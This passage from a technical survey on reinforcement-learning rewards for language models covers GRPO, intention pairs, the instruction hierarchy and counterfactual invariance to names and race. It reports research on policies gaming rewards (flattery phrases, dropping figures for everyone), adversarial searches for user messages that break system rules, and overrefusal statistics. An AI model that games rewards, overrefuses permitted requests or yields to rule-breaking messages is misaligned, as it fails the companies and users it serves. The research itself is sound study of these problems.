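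The bound also cannot exceed log N when it compares N alternatives, as *ENIGMA* (2025) notes. With only two readers, the limit is 1 bit, and small differences in wording could be enough to reach it. If each word of a 200-word summary is 5% more probable under the summary's own intention, the whole summary is about 17,000 times more probable, and the score is almost exactly 1 bit whether or not the summary's figures are right. Training time is less of an obstacle. *ENIGMA* found that comparing every response with every principle made training steps about ten times slower, but a version that reused comparisons across a batch took at most 1.2 times as long as training without comparisons.

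### How GRPO compares responses

Many developers now train language models with *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, and the grader gives each a reward rᵢ. The *advantage* of a response is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Lambert describes this as comparing several answers to a single question. If two of eight summaries for the public correctly drop the figures, those two each have an advantage of 1.73 and the other six each have −0.58.

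If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the policy nothing. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that only prompts with both successes and failures give a useful signal. A policy that drops the figures for the public 5% of the time will get all eight summaries wrong in about 66% of groups. The developer could keep sampling until the group contains both a success and a failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that this takes an average of

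1 / (s(1 − s)) − 1

responses, where s is the success rate. That is 3 responses when s is 50%, but about 20 when s is 5%.

A policy that always keeps the figures learns nothing from GRPO, even with balanced cases, because GRPO learns from differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. This policy's responses to a given prompt all earn the same reward, since keeping the figures is always correct for auditors and always wrong for the public. The developer would first have to teach it to drop the figures occasionally, perhaps by fine-tuning it on a few written examples.

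*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) lists several methods that select prompts with success rates near one half. Some measure the success rate first, and others predict it from earlier training or similar prompts. These methods could unbalance paired cases. If the policy is right 98% of the time for auditors and 50% for the public, they will select almost only public notices, and the policy can then improve its reward by leaving out the figures for everyone. A method that measures success rates often will eventually select auditor cases again, but selecting or rejecting both members of a pair together is simpler.

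### Making a pair-level reward work with GRPO

The request for the auditor and the request for the public are different prompts, so GRPO never compares responses to one with responses to the other. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* identifies this as the reason GRPO cannot enforce a relationship between two versions of a prompt. If the developer estimates p(1 − q) from the two groups and gives every response that number as its reward, subtracting the group mean leaves zero, and the policy learns nothing.

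The solution is to work out what each response contributes to the pair's reward. Writing ∇ for the gradient, the direction of change in the model's weights that increases a quantity fastest,

∇[p(1 − q)] = (1 − q)∇p − p∇q.

A summary for the auditor should therefore earn 1 − q if it keeps the figures, and a summary for the public should earn p if it drops them. The developer can estimate p from the auditor group and q from the public group. If p is 90% and q is 76%, a correct summary earns 0.24 for the auditor and 0.90 for the public, so training concentrates on summaries for the public, which the policy gets wrong more often.

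But ordinary GRPO would undo this. Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards removes any factor they all share, so rewards of 0 and 0.24 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1. The developer would end up with the own-intention reward again. To keep the pair's weights, they have to multiply the advantages by 1 − q and p after GRPO standardises them.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* derives its rewards in a similar way but for the opposite purpose, to make average scores equal when a change should be irrelevant. A response's own score would otherwise affect the estimated gap between the two groups, so the method leaves that score out of its group's mean. The both-right reward doesn't need this correction because each weight comes entirely from the other group.

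Another option is to put both members of the pair in one prompt. In *NormWorlds-CF*, Zhang (2026) gave models two versions of a small set of rules and asked what had changed. In one example, apprentices may not enter an archive, but anyone on an emergency rescue may, and the rescue rule takes priority. Removing the emergency makes entry forbidden, removing the priority leaves the conflict unresolved, and adding an unrelated fact changes nothing.

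Zhang used GRPO to compare a reward for the change in the final answer, a reward for getting the whole record of changes exactly right, and a reward with partial credit. The exact reward often gave all the responses in a group the same score. In tests with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, partial credit worked best for describing changes to the answer, the supporting rules and the status of each argument. The exact reward best preserved the model's ability to name the kind of edit, and the answer-only reward weakened it. None of the rewards solved the task of producing a completely correct record. A model that can describe the difference between two cases may also fail to act on it when it sees only one, as it would when a client asks for a shorter inspection report.

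### A scorer that reads the principle

The own-intention reward needs a grader whose scores depend on the intention. A simple program may be enough to check a notice for figures, but not to judge whether it is reassuring. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reason about a written principle, a prompt and several responses, then score and rank the responses. They trained it with GRPO on about 4,000 examples covering 150 principles.

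They then tested it on 50 new principles, using 1,002 rankings that several language models agreed on and two people had checked. It put 81.9% of response pairs in the right order, compared with 71.3% for the Qwen3 model it started from and 82.5% for the much larger GPT-4.1. Conventional reward models, which produce a score without written reasoning, got between 63.0% and 71.4%. A version trained and run without principles got 67.4%.

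That last result shows that the principles helped, but also that a scorer can get two thirds of these comparisons right without them. The test doesn't use reversed pairs like those Pitis and colleagues built, so a developer should test such a scorer on reversed pairs before relying on it for intention pairs.

Fine-tuning the scorer on example judgements, instead of training it with GRPO, reduced its accuracy to 62.3%, below that of the original model. Yu and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning encouraged the scorer to memorise.

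They also used the scorer to train another copy of Qwen3-8B, with 2,000 prompts and one principle about handling unsafe requests. The trained model refused safe requests slightly less often and offered more alternatives when it refused unsafe ones. Since the principle never changed, this experiment shows that the scorer can teach a fixed behaviour, but not that it can teach a model to switch between behaviours. To teach switching, the developer would give the scorer the auditor's principle in one case and the public's in the other.

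### Training on instructions that agree or conflict

Developers have used similar rewards on a large scale to teach models which party's intention should prevail. A company that builds a product on a model usually writes a *system message*, and its customers write *user messages*. Under the *instruction hierarchy*, the system message takes priority if the two conflict.

In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) built 7,192 training cases and had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite half of the user messages to conflict with the system message. In one case, the system message requires at least eight highlighted sections, and the rewritten user message asks for no special formatting. A program checks whether the response obeys the system message. The researchers also told the model being trained to reason about how the two messages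 relate before answering.

Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a separate benchmark of conflicting instructions rose from 46.5% to 63.5%. Its accuracy also rose slightly when the instructions agreed, from 89.0% to 89.9%. Random rewards brought no improvement in conflicts, so the gain came from rewarding the right responses. Telling the newer and larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to reason about the two messages raised its accuracy in conflicts from 71.1% to 91.0%, and training added only 1.5 percentage points.

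In all of these training cases, the right response obeys the system message, so the model never has to learn when a familiar restriction no longer applies. A model trained only to protect passwords could learn to refuse whenever it sees one. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) calls this *overrefusal* and adds cases in which refusing earns no reward, such as one where the system message contains a password but says it is not confidential. These cases work like intention pairs, because the right response to the same request for the password depends on the system message.

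The OpenAI researchers trained GPT-5-Mini while another model searched for user messages that would make it break the rules. Average success over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On overrefusal cases similar to those in training, success rose from 79% to 100%, but on another dataset it barely changed (91% before and 90% after). In ordinary conversation, the model's win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell slightly, from 71% to 66%.

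The programs in these studies mostly check obedience to the higher-priority message, while a company also wants its customers to get useful answers. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *HIPO*, used a language model to score these two aims separately from 0 to 1. They trained on equal numbers of agreeing and conflicting cases and required an average obedience score of at least 0.7. GRPO standardises the scores separately, and the method adds the advantages:

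A = A_user + λ · A_system.

The weight λ grows while average obedience is below 0.7 and shrinks towards zero when it is above.

The table gives the scores of Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, on conflicting cases.

| Training reward | Obedience to system message | Usefulness to user |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Obedience only | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Usefulness only | 0.50 | 0.66 |
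| Usefulness, with the obedience requirement | 0.70 | 0.56 |

The requirement worked about as intended, but it applies to an average, so a policy can satisfy it by following some system messages perfectly and others hardly at all.

Most conflicts in these datasets concern restrictions, such as a required format or a secret. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) instead uses cases in which the system and user messages set different tasks. The system message might ask the model to put the user message inside XML tags, while the user message asks it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The right response applies the system message's operation to the user message. The researchers made 9,544 such cases from ordered pairs of instructions and used a program to compute the right and wrong responses. Swapping the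 two instructions changes which operation is right, so a model can't succeed by preferring one kind of task.

They trained with DPO and measured performance with a conflict as a percentage of performance without one. Averaged over four benchmarks with different kinds of conflict, this percentage rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma 4 12B. Adding the new cases to an existing set of conflicts about restrictions raised it by 18.0 and 10.5 points. Average performance on tasks without conflicts changed by less than 2 points. But in a few instances the models did better with a conflict than without one, which suggests that they had learned to react to the conflict itself. The researchers recommend mixing in cases without conflicts.

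### Choosing a reward

If a grader can recognise the right response for each reader, the balanced own-intention reward is the best default. It gives partial credit when only one response in a pair is right, and GRPO can use it without modification. The both-right rate and each reader's success rate are still worth tracking during training, because the average can be good even when the policy serves one reader badly.

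If the success rate for one reader lags behind, the developer can apply the pair's weights to the advantages. They could also set a minimum success rate for that reader and adjust that reader's weight automatically, as *HIPO* does for obedience. The minimum is useful when the cases have to keep realistic proportions, because it still applies to public notices when they are only 5% of the data.

An information reward makes the most sense when the developer can describe contrasting intentions but can't say in advance what a good response to each would be. Even then, someone should read samples for both readers to check that the policy is moving in the right direction. A small set of graded pairs would check this more reliably and could also serve as the anchor.

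These rewards judge only the final response. Rewarding the written reasoning as well makes sense only if that reasoning affects what the policy does.

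## Keeping behaviour the same when irrelevant details change

Intention pairs teach a policy when to change its response, but they do little to stop it from also reacting to details that shouldn't matter, especially if the grader overlooks the resulting difference in quality. A grader that only checks for figures would give full marks to a policy that writes a careful summary when the inspector is called Mark and a careless one when she is called Maria. To prevent this, a developer can add irrelevant pairs, which differ only in such a detail, and penalise the policy for treating the two cases differently.

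### Two signatures of invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give the requirement a formal definition. Let Z be the detail that should not matter, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and nothing else had changed. *Counterfactual invariance* to Z means that a predictor f gives the same output whichever value Z takes:

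f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

Ordinary data never contain both X(z) and X(z′), because each report has only one inspector. Veitch and colleagues therefore look for a statistical pattern that every invariant predictor must show in ordinary data, and penalise models that don't show it. The right pattern depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

Suppose a model predicts whether readers will vote a product review helpful. Here the text causes the label, because readers vote after reading. The irrelevant detail is whether the review is positive. Positive reviews may still get more votes, perhaps because people who buy books tend both to write cheerful reviews and to vote generously. An invariant predictor can use only the parts of the text that the reviewer's sentiment does not affect. If those parts are also statistically unrelated to sentiment,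 as Veitch and colleagues assume, the predictions should have the same distribution for positive and negative reviews:

f(X) ⊥ Z.

Now suppose a model predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review, and the irrelevant detail is the genre. The label causes the text, because the reviewer forms an opinion and then writes to explain it. If the comedies in the data have better ratings than the horror films, an accurate predictor will give comedies higher scores on average without paying any attention to genre. Its predictions should match across genres only among films with the same true rating Y:

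f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

The second pattern can also apply when the text causes the label, if Z and Y are linked through how the data was selected rather than through a shared cause.

A developer who picks the wrong pattern may make a model's predictions less stable. Veitch and colleagues trained a model to predict from reviews whether an Amazon product belonged to the "Clothing" category, a case where the label causes the text. They then tested it by swapping positive and negative adjectives. Its predictions became more stable when they penalised differences within each category, but less stable than before when they penalised the overall difference.

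### What ordinary data cannot establish

The right pattern in a log is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model ignores an irrelevant detail. Suppose a model keeps the figures in half of Maria's reports and half of Mark's, so its choices are statistically independent of the name. If half of each inspector's reports are long, two different models would fit this log. One keeps the figures in every long report, and the other keeps them in Maria's long reports and Mark's short ones. Changing the name would never affect the first model's choice but would always reverse the second's. An analyst could detect the second model by also looking at length, but another model might rely on something that nobody recorded.

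Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, analyse this problem for a single yes-or-no outcome. If the model keeps the figures with the same probability p for both names, their formula implies that the share of reports unaffected by the name can lie anywhere between |1 − 2p| and 1. At least 80% of reports are unaffected when p = 0.9, but the share could be zero when p = 0.5. They also prove that no set of conditional independences, on its own, puts a lower limit on this share.

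They also show that, among discrete causal models that satisfy the independences, the invariant ones have measure zero. Loosely, a model drawn at random from that set would almost never be invariant. But training doesn't draw models at random, and in the experiments by Veitch and colleagues the right penalty made predictions more stable. So the penalties can still be useful, but the theorem is a reason to test for invariance directly.

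They also show that in almost all discrete causal models, an invariant function can use only inputs that Z does not affect, so if Z affects every input, the function has to be constant. If the developer defined the change as sending a different inspector, the measurements and notes would change too, and a summary that stayed the same could contain almost no information. The developer avoids this by changing only the name on the page.

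Edited pairs allow a direct test because a developer can run a policy on both versions of a request as often as they like and compare its behaviour on each report. Nobody can rerun history with another inspector to make the same comparison. Veitch and colleagues note that training on such pairs enforces invariance itself, rather than a statistical pattern that can differ from it. They warn that good pairs are hard to produce for text, and that models may not generalise well from them.

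One reason is that a pair tests only the words it changes. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signalled a user's race through a first name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. The study, which also covered gender, used 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to measure how each cue shifted three models' answers. The average correlation was about 0.66 between shifts caused by different types of cue for the same race, and about 0.98 between shifts caused by the same type of cue for different races. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, even the direction of the racial gap depended on the cue. A policy that ignores the inspector's first name may therefore still react to her dialect, so a developer should build irrelevant pairs with several types of cue and reserve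 at least one type for testing.

### A penalty inside the reward model

Some counterfactuals are harder to write than a change of name. If a reward model should ignore length, the developer would need a response of half the length that is otherwise the same. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, therefore use a statistical penalty. They sort responses into groups by the irrelevant feature, such as bands of length, and train the reward model to minimise

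preference loss + λ · Σ MMD(scores in group m, scores in group m′), summed over pairs of groups.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. The MMD penalty pushes the reward model f towards independence from Z (f ⊥ Z), which the researchers call "merely a necessary condition" for invariance. They also test a conditional version that compares the distributions separately for responses people chose and responses they rejected.

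In a test of flattery, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." to 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones, then trained a reward model and a policy. With an ordinary reward model, the policy used the phrase in all 50 sampled responses for 92.67% of test prompts. The overall penalty reduced this to 62.64%, and the conditional penalty to 19.78%.

The analysis by Veitch and colleagues suggests why the conditional version did better. People normally judge a response after reading it, so the text causes the label. In this dataset, however, the researchers added the phrase according to the label. An ideal reward model would ignore the phrase and give every chosen response 1 and every rejected response 0. It would still average 0.8 on responses with the phrase and 0.2 on those without it, so the overall penalty would count against it, but the conditional one would not.

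On film reviews, the conditional penalty reduced bias the most, but it also lowered accuracy on reviews that mentioned the concept being tested. The researchers filtered the training data so that a concept such as music went with positive reviews, then measured how far the concept's presence tilted the model's verdicts. The average size of this bias was 18.2 with the ordinary reward model, 11.7 with the overall penalty and 6.2 with the conditional penalty. Accuracy on reviews that mentioned the concept was 73.9%, 88.0% and 57.6%, respectively. A model that always gave the same verdict would have no bias, so a drop in bias is an improvement only if the model remains accurate.

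These penalties also require the developer to name the irrelevant feature in advance. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* by splitting the model's internal representation in two. The score depends on only one part. An adversary is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, so that training can remove the information that makes those predictions possible. In a similar flattery test, training on the manipulated data lowered this model's accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 11.4 for a standard reward model. That is encouraging, but the method can't distinguish a good reason for a preference from a cue that always accompanies it. If every chosen response had contained the flattering phrase, the phrase would have looked like a cause of the preference.

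### Pairs that differ in race or gender

An invariant reward model would not guarantee an invariant policy, and most existing reward models are not invariant. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* therefore applies the penalty to the policy. Demir, Shen and colleagues built 2,582 pairs of prompts. In 1,636 pairs, the two prompts differ only in whether a person is black or white, and in the other 946, only in whether a person is female or male. The language model Kimi K2.5 wrote the pairs, and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled them using guidelines that the researchers had developed with domain experts.

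| Label | Pairs | What the two responses should do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Give the same content in the same tone | Cooking instructions |
| Dependent | 379 | Differ where the attribute changes a correct answer | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | Either differ or stay the same | Advice before a blind date |

The researchers started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model without chat training. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts from conversations that never mention people, so that it would start with as little bias as possible. Then they trained it for 1,000 steps on invariant pairs with GRPO, which compares responses to the same prompt. A Skywork reward model scored the responses. They compared this ordinary training with four objectives that link the two halves of a pair.

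*Response Matching* penalises differences between the model's next-word probabilities under the two prompts. This is stricter than necessary, since the responses should use different pronouns if one prompt is about a woman and the other is about a man.

*Reward Symmetrization* swaps the demographic words in a response, scores the swapped version under the other prompt, and averages that score with the original. Averaging doesn't penalise a gap between the two scores, so a response that scores 10 and 2 gets 6, which beats a response that scores 5 under both prompts.

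*Reward Expectation Matching* does penalise the gap. If μ and μ′ are the average scores of the responses to the two prompts, each under its own prompt, it adds the penalty

½ (μ − μ′)².

*Transformed Reward Expectation Matching* also penalises gaps between averages, but scores both sets of responses under the same prompt.

### Why both sets need the same prompt

Scores for different prompts aren't on a common scale, so a gap between two averages may not reflect a difference in behaviour. Suppose a reward model adds 2 to every score when the inspector is Maria. If the policy writes equally good summaries for Maria and Mark, and both sets would average 5 without the added 2, Maria's average 7 and Mark's average 5. The behaviour is identical, but the gap is 2 and the penalty is ½ × 2² = 2. Training would reduce this penalty by making Maria's summaries worse or Mark's better.

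The shift can also hide a real difference. If Maria's summaries are worth only 3, both sets average 5 and the penalty is zero.

The developer can solve both problems by scoring both sets of summaries under Maria's prompt, and then both under Mark's. Before each round, the developer changes the inspector's name in the summaries to match the prompt.

| True quality (Maria's, Mark's) | Each under its own prompt | Both under Maria's prompt | Both under Mark's prompt |
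|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 7, 5 | 7, 7 | 5, 5 |
| 3, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 7 | 3, 5 |

The extra 2 now applies to both sets or to neither, so it cancels. The transformed objective adds up the penalties for the two comparisons.

In the study, a fixed set of rules swaps the words. The rules change "her" to "him" or "his", as the sentence requires, and leave phrases such as "Black Friday" alone. They can't change names, so a developer who used them on the inspection report would have to add that step.

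Equal average scores still don't guarantee equal treatment. Two summaries can contain different recommendations and get the same score, and a mixture of excellent and poor summaries can have the same average as a set of mediocre ones. The penalty covers only differences that affect the reward model's scores.

### Every remedy slowed the bias and none prevented it

Ordinary training made responses more helpful and widened the differences between groups. The researchers used the DiscrimEval benchmark to ask the model for yes-or-no decisions about people who differed only in race or gender, and ordinary training ended with the largest gap. It also ended with the lowest accuracy on questions where the right answer is to treat groups equally, taken from a benchmark that Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*.

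The policy seems to learn to tailor its responses to the group named in the prompt because the Skywork model gives a small bonus for doing so. For example, when a user asked for help choosing a health insurance plan for a black grandmother, the model with ordinary training recommended "culturally competent" support and a search for "Black Medicare navigators". For a white grandmother, it gave general advice. The model trained with the transformed objective gave similar advice for both.

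All four remedies reduced the bias while lowering the reward only slightly. The transformed objective got the best ratings when three language models scored open-ended answers on substance, tone, assumed ability and unnecessary comments about the person. None of the remedies kept the model as even-handed as it had been before reinforcement learning, and Reward Expectation Matching ended with a much larger DiscrimEval gap than the original model had. But the original model was not very helpful, so restoring its even-handedness was only part of the aim.

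Forced-choice tests missed much of the problem. After ordinary training, the model was more accurate and less biased on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, but its open-ended answers got worse on all four criteria. Response Matching also did well on forced choices but poorly on open-ended answers, where its responses to the two prompts in a pair began alike and then diverged. When asked how to reach a savings goal, one version told a white user that race has no bearing on saving, but referred a black user to black-led banks and churches. Reward Symmetrization had a different weakness. It added whole paragraphs about race or gender, perhaps because such passages score well under both prompts.

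The ratings of open-ended answers are noisy. Each judge saw one response at a time and had to estimate how it would have rated the other version. Agreement between judges, corrected for chance, was only 0.26 to 0.39, where 1 is perfect. Averaging over many pairs reduces this noise. The study also used only one small policy and one reward model, so the effect might differ in size for larger models, but any reward model that prefers tailored responses would create the same pressure.

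### Combining the two demands

A developer who wants a policy to follow the reader and ignore the inspector's name should apply the penalty only to irrelevant pairs. On intention pairs, it would work directly against the reward. Suppose a correct summary scores 1 and an incorrect one 0, and the policy keeps the figures with probability p for the auditor and q for the public. Under the auditor's request, the two sets of summaries average p and q, a gap of p − q = S, the intention sensitivity. Under the public's request, they average 1 − p and 1 − q, which gives a gap of the same size. The transformed penalty is therefore ½S² + ½S² = S². With weight α and equal numbers of each reader, the policy would earn

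(1 + S)/2 − αS²,

which is highest at S = 1/(4α) for any α above 0.25. With α = 1, the best possible policy would have a sensitivity of only 0.25. A smaller α leaves S = 1 as the optimum but weakens the incentive to reach it.

Irrelevant pairs should also keep their ordinary reward, since a policy that wrote the same useless summary for everyone would satisfy the penalty.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* tests a similar mixture, with the penalty on invariant pairs and the ordinary reward on dependent pairs and on prompts that don't mention people. On dependent pairs, judges' ratings fell under ordinary training but stayed near their starting level with either of the two remedies, and the models still used the person's race or gender. However, on multiple-choice questions that call for treating groups differently, models trained with the transformed objective were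 less accurate than those trained ordinarily, and the DiscrimEval gap was equally large with and without the remedies. The model had learned part of the distinction between the two kinds of pair, but the penalty seems to have made it somewhat too reluctant to treat groups differently.

The dependent pairs had only a general reward for quality. Intention pairs have a more specific one, because the grader knows which summary each reader needs, and this should protect sensitivity better. The developer still has to check. A simple way is to cross the two changes, so that each report appears with both readers and both names. Suppose a policy keeps the figures at these rates:

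| Reader | Maria | Mark | Effect of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Public | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Intention sensitivity S | 0.65 | 0.83 | |

In the full table, the policy serves Maria's public readers much worse than Mark's, but a test that used only auditors would show almost no effect of the name. If training with the penalty brought the name effects close to zero but also reduced S to 0.5, the penalty would be too strong or some pairs would be mislabelled.

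Telling a model to be fair is no substitute for this. Wang, Phan and colleagues tried four prompts that other researchers had proposed for reducing bias, and in nearly every case the models became worse at recognising differences that matter. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would say that neither sex was after being asked to be fair. Prompts that encouraged models to recognise differences, however, led them to treat groups differently when they shouldn't. Speech models show the same trade-off. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) found that explicitly stating a speaker's demographic group improved the personalisation users had asked for but also increased stereotyping.

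It may help to have a model first decide whether group membership should matter in a case, and then answer the question. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten models. This approach was best at recognising warranted differences in 28 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. But some errors moved to the first step, and correcting the first decision did not always improve the final answer.

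### Who decides what is irrelevant

No statistical method can determine which details should be irrelevant, and Veitch and colleagues leave that to the analyst's judgement in each use. A natural standard for a policy that serves a principal is that a detail is irrelevant if the principal would endorse the same response after it changed. But principals can't label thousands of pairs, so developers have to predict their judgements.

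*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) has a language model judge whether each demographic term in a question is critical, meaning that removing it would change which facts, rules or constraints determine the correct answer. The system removes the other demographic terms before answering the question. This works best for factual questions and is harder to apply to requests for advice, where the right tone may depend on who is asking.

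Wang, Phan and colleagues distinguish descriptive questions, which have a reasonably objective answer, from normative ones, which people will answer differently depending on their values. Their descriptive questions include whether US law lets a synagogue prefer Reform Jews over Presbyterians when hiring an executive director, and their normative ones include whether there should be a greater effort to hire black management analysts. The law can also overrule the principal. An employer might endorse different responses for applicants of different races, but federal law generally forbids acting on that preference.

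Demir, Shen and colleagues count a pair as dependent only if the label cites the specific content that should differ, and they put unclear cases in the agnostic class. They chose to publish their pairs but not their scoring rubrics, to avoid presenting contestable judgements as ground truth. The agnostic class is a sensible precaution for training, since a developer can leave the penalty off when either response would be acceptable.

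The same detail can be irrelevant in one request and informative in another. If the client says the summary is for the auditor, an attached noticeboard template should not change whether the model keeps the figures. If the client writes only "shorten this", the template is evidence about the reader, and a model trained to ignore it would infer the client's intention less accurately. The developer should therefore penalise reactions to such details only when the request states the intention.

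A principal can also make an otherwise irrelevant detail relevant. A client might ask for summaries of reports by Maria, an inspector, to include her figures because she is new and the auditor wants to check her work. Her name is then part of the stated intention. The training data should contain some requests like this so that the policy doesn't learn to ignore names when the client has asked it to use them.

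## Finding which path carries the effect

Even if a policy responds to the intended reader and ignores the inspector's name, the developer may want to know how the reader affects the summary. Many models write some reasoning before they answer, so suppose the policy writes a short note about who the reader is and then writes the summary. The intention can affect the summary through this note, or directly, because the policy can still read the request while it writes the summary. A developer who plans to reward accurate notes, or to monitor the policy by reading them, needs to know how much of the effect takes each path.

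### Direct and indirect effects

The note is a *mediator*, a variable on the path from a cause to its effect. *Mediation analysis* measures how much of the effect passes through the mediator. The standard definitions are in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), which Pearl first presented in 2001.

Let Y be 1 if the summary keeps the figures and 0 if it drops them. Let M(P) be the note that the policy writes when the reader is the auditor, and M(Q) the note it writes when the reader is the public. Y(P, M(Q)) is then the outcome when the request names the auditor but the note is one that the policy would have written for the public. Changing the intention from Q to P has these effects:

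total effect = E[Y(P, M(P))] − E[Y(Q, M(Q))]

natural direct effect = E[Y(P, M(Q))] − E[Y(Q, M(Q))]

natural indirect effect = E[Y(Q, M(P))] − E[Y(Q, M(Q))]

The total effect is the intention sensitivity S. The direct effect changes the request and leaves the notes as they were, while the indirect effect changes the notes and leaves the request as it was. Under some assumptions, a developer can compute each average from ordinary runs with the *mediation formula*:

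E[Y(i, M(j))] = Σ E[Y | i, m] · Pr(m | j), summed over notes m.

Suppose the policy behaves like this:

| Intention | Note names the auditor | Figures kept after an "auditor" note | Figures kept after a "public" note |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (auditor) | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Q (public) | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

If both the request and the notes are for the auditor, the policy keeps the figures with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.895. If the request is for the auditor but the notes are for the public, the probability is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.51. The same calculation gives the probabilities for the other two combinations.

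| Request | Notes as for the auditor | Notes as for the public |
|---|---|---|
| For the auditor | 0.895 | 0.51 |
| For the public | 0.64 | 0.22 |

The total effect is 0.895 − 0.22 = 0.675. The direct effect is 0.51 − 0.22 = 0.29. The remaining 0.895 − 0.51 = 0.385, or 57% of the total effect, passes through the note.

Pearl's indirect effect is slightly larger, at 0.64 − 0.22 = 0.42, because it holds the request at Q instead of P. Switching the note from "public" to "auditor" raises the rate by 0.60 when the request is for the public, but by only 0.55 when it is for the auditor. So the direct effect and Pearl's indirect effect add up to 0.71, which is more than the total effect. Pearl proves that the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from P to Q. That reverse indirect effect is −0.385 here. In linear models, the direct and indirect effects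 do add up to the total.

*Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) defines the indirect effect at either level of the cause, so a developer should state which level they used. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), Robins and Greenland's older terms for the two parts that add up to the total effect are the *pure direct effect* and the *total indirect effect*.

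Pearl also defines a *controlled* direct effect, which holds the mediator at one fixed value. Changing the request would raise the rate by 0.25 if every note named the auditor, and by 0.30 if every note named the public. The natural direct effect averages these two effects, weighted by how often each kind of note occurs among those the policy writes for the public. The natural and controlled effects can differ, as in Pearl's example of a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and whose treatment works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because this patient takes no aspirin when untreated, but the treatment has a controlled direct effect if everyone takes aspirin.

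We can also use the split to predict the effect of better notes. If the policy always wrote the right note and nothing else changed, S would rise from 0.675 to 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. It would still be 0.15 short of 1 because some summaries don't follow a correct note.

### Assumptions, and how a model relaxes them

*Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) lists four assumptions behind the formula. Two are that the intention shares no hidden cause with the note or with the summary, and choosing the intention by coin toss guarantees both. A third is that the note and the summary share no hidden cause. The coin toss doesn't guarantee this, because the policy chooses its own notes.

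For example, suppose half of the reports to be summarized for the public are full of tables. The policy writes "auditor" in its note for 80% of these reports and keeps the figures in 90% of their summaries, whichever note it wrote. For the other reports, the rates are 20% and 10%. A developer who pools all the reports will find figures in 74% of the summaries that follow an "auditor" note and in 26% of those that follow a "public" note, although the note has no effect. Comparing summaries of the same report that follow different notes avoids this mistake.

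The remaining assumption is *cross-world independence*. The summary that would follow a given note under one intention must be unrelated to which note the policy would have written under the other. Researchers usually can't check this with people, because they would have to test the same person twice. Pearl points out that the only way to learn how much aspirin a patient would take if treated is to treat them, and then they can't be in the untreated group. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that the same formulas hold without this assumption if one changes the definitions of the two effects.

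A developer can run the model on both requests, save the notes, paste a note written for the public into the run for the auditor, and let the model write the summary from there. This measures E[Y(P, M(Q))] directly. Hidden causes are also less of a problem, because a language model samples each word afresh given the text so far. For a fixed prompt, if the mediator is everything the model wrote before the summary, nothing hidden can link the note to the summary. But if the developer records only which reader the note names, the rest of the note, such as a remark about totals, can still confound the comparison.

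Pasting also provides more examples of rare combinations of request and note. In 400 runs for the auditor, only about 40 notes name the public, so the estimate of 0.40 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.25 to 0.55. Pasting such notes into 400 runs narrows the interval to between 0.35 and 0.45. But if a policy almost never names the wrong audience, its reaction to a pasted note that contradicts the request may reveal little about how it uses its own notes.

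Some effects can't be identified from ordinary data even without confounding. Suppose the policy writes a note, then an outline, then the summary, and the developer wants to measure only the effect that passes from the note to the outline to the summary. In a single run, the outline and the summary both follow the same note, but isolating this path requires the outline to follow one note and the summary another. Pearl shows that data from ordinary runs can't substitute for this combination. A developer who controls the model can generate the outline from one note, then generate the summary from that outline and the other note.

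### Swapping activations between prompts

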